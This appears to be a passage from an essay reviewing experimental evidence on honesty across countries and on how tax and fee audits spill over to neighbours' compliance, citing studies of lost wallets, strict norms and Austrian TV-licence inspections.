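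The comparison also cannot reveal a tipping point. Countries might have settled at different equilibria of the same game, or each might have its own single equilibrium. Students' beliefs about whether most people are fair had no clear effect on their average claims, although those who thought others were fair claimed the maximum less often. In *Societal Differences in Honesty*, an earlier version with 16 countries, students' beliefs about how others behaved correlated with their own honesty, but this may be because dishonest people assume that others are like them.

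Other studies have found smaller differences or none. *Cut From the Same Cloth* compared students and coffee-shop customers in five countries that differed in corruption, and found limited and similar dishonesty in all of them, although people had predicted differences. *Are Some Countries More Honest than Others*, which describes a tax experiment in Sweden and Italy, calls the earlier results mixed. Several abstract tasks had shown little difference between countries, while experiments presented as decisions about taxes or bribes had shown more. People may apply their country's norms only when a situation reminds them of those norms.

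Strict norms do not guarantee honesty either. Aycinena, Rentschler and colleagues (2022), in *Social norms and dishonesty across societies*, found that people with very strict norms, who considered a small lie as unacceptable as a large one, were more likely to lie as much as possible. Someone who sees no moral difference between small and large lies may have little reason to stop at a small one. The study also found more rule violations in countries where more people held very strict civic norms.

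Comparisons outside the laboratory depend on what researchers count as honest. In a 2019 study of lost wallets, Alain Cohn and colleagues recorded whether people emailed the owner. *Civic honesty around the globe*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists a 2023 study in China that found a similar rate of emails. But that study also counted the wallets that could be recovered, and by that measure people in China were considerably more honest than the original results suggested.

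### What audits do to other people's honesty

Randomised audits and warnings give better evidence of cause and effect than comparisons between countries. If honesty spreads, catching one person should also make others more honest. Johannes Rincke and Christian Traxler tested this in 2011 with Austrian households that had not paid the fee for owning a television. For every three households that inspectors caught, the inspections led about one other household in the neighbourhood to start paying.

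This effect is too small for honesty to spread by itself. Three detections lead one more household to start paying. Even if that household influenced others as strongly as a detection does, it would bring in only a third of a household, which would bring in a ninth, and so on, for a total of 1.5. By contrast, dishonesty spreads in Sah's four-period example because each dishonest person makes more than one other person dishonest.

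Francesco Drago, Friederike Mengel and Traxler (2020) studied a field experiment in which possible evaders of the same fee received letters. Households that received no letter were more likely to start paying if their close neighbours had received one. In the same year, William Boning and colleagues reported an experiment in which American tax officers visited firms that seemed to be behind on payroll taxes. The visited firms paid substantially more, and other clients of their tax preparers paid slightly more, but the visited firms' subsidiaries paid slightly less. Letters had no detectable effect on connected firms.

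These responses could come from fear of inspection, new beliefs about how many others pay, or both. If people pay only because they fear inspection, evasion should return as that fear fades after inspectors leave, whereas new beliefs about how many others pay could last.
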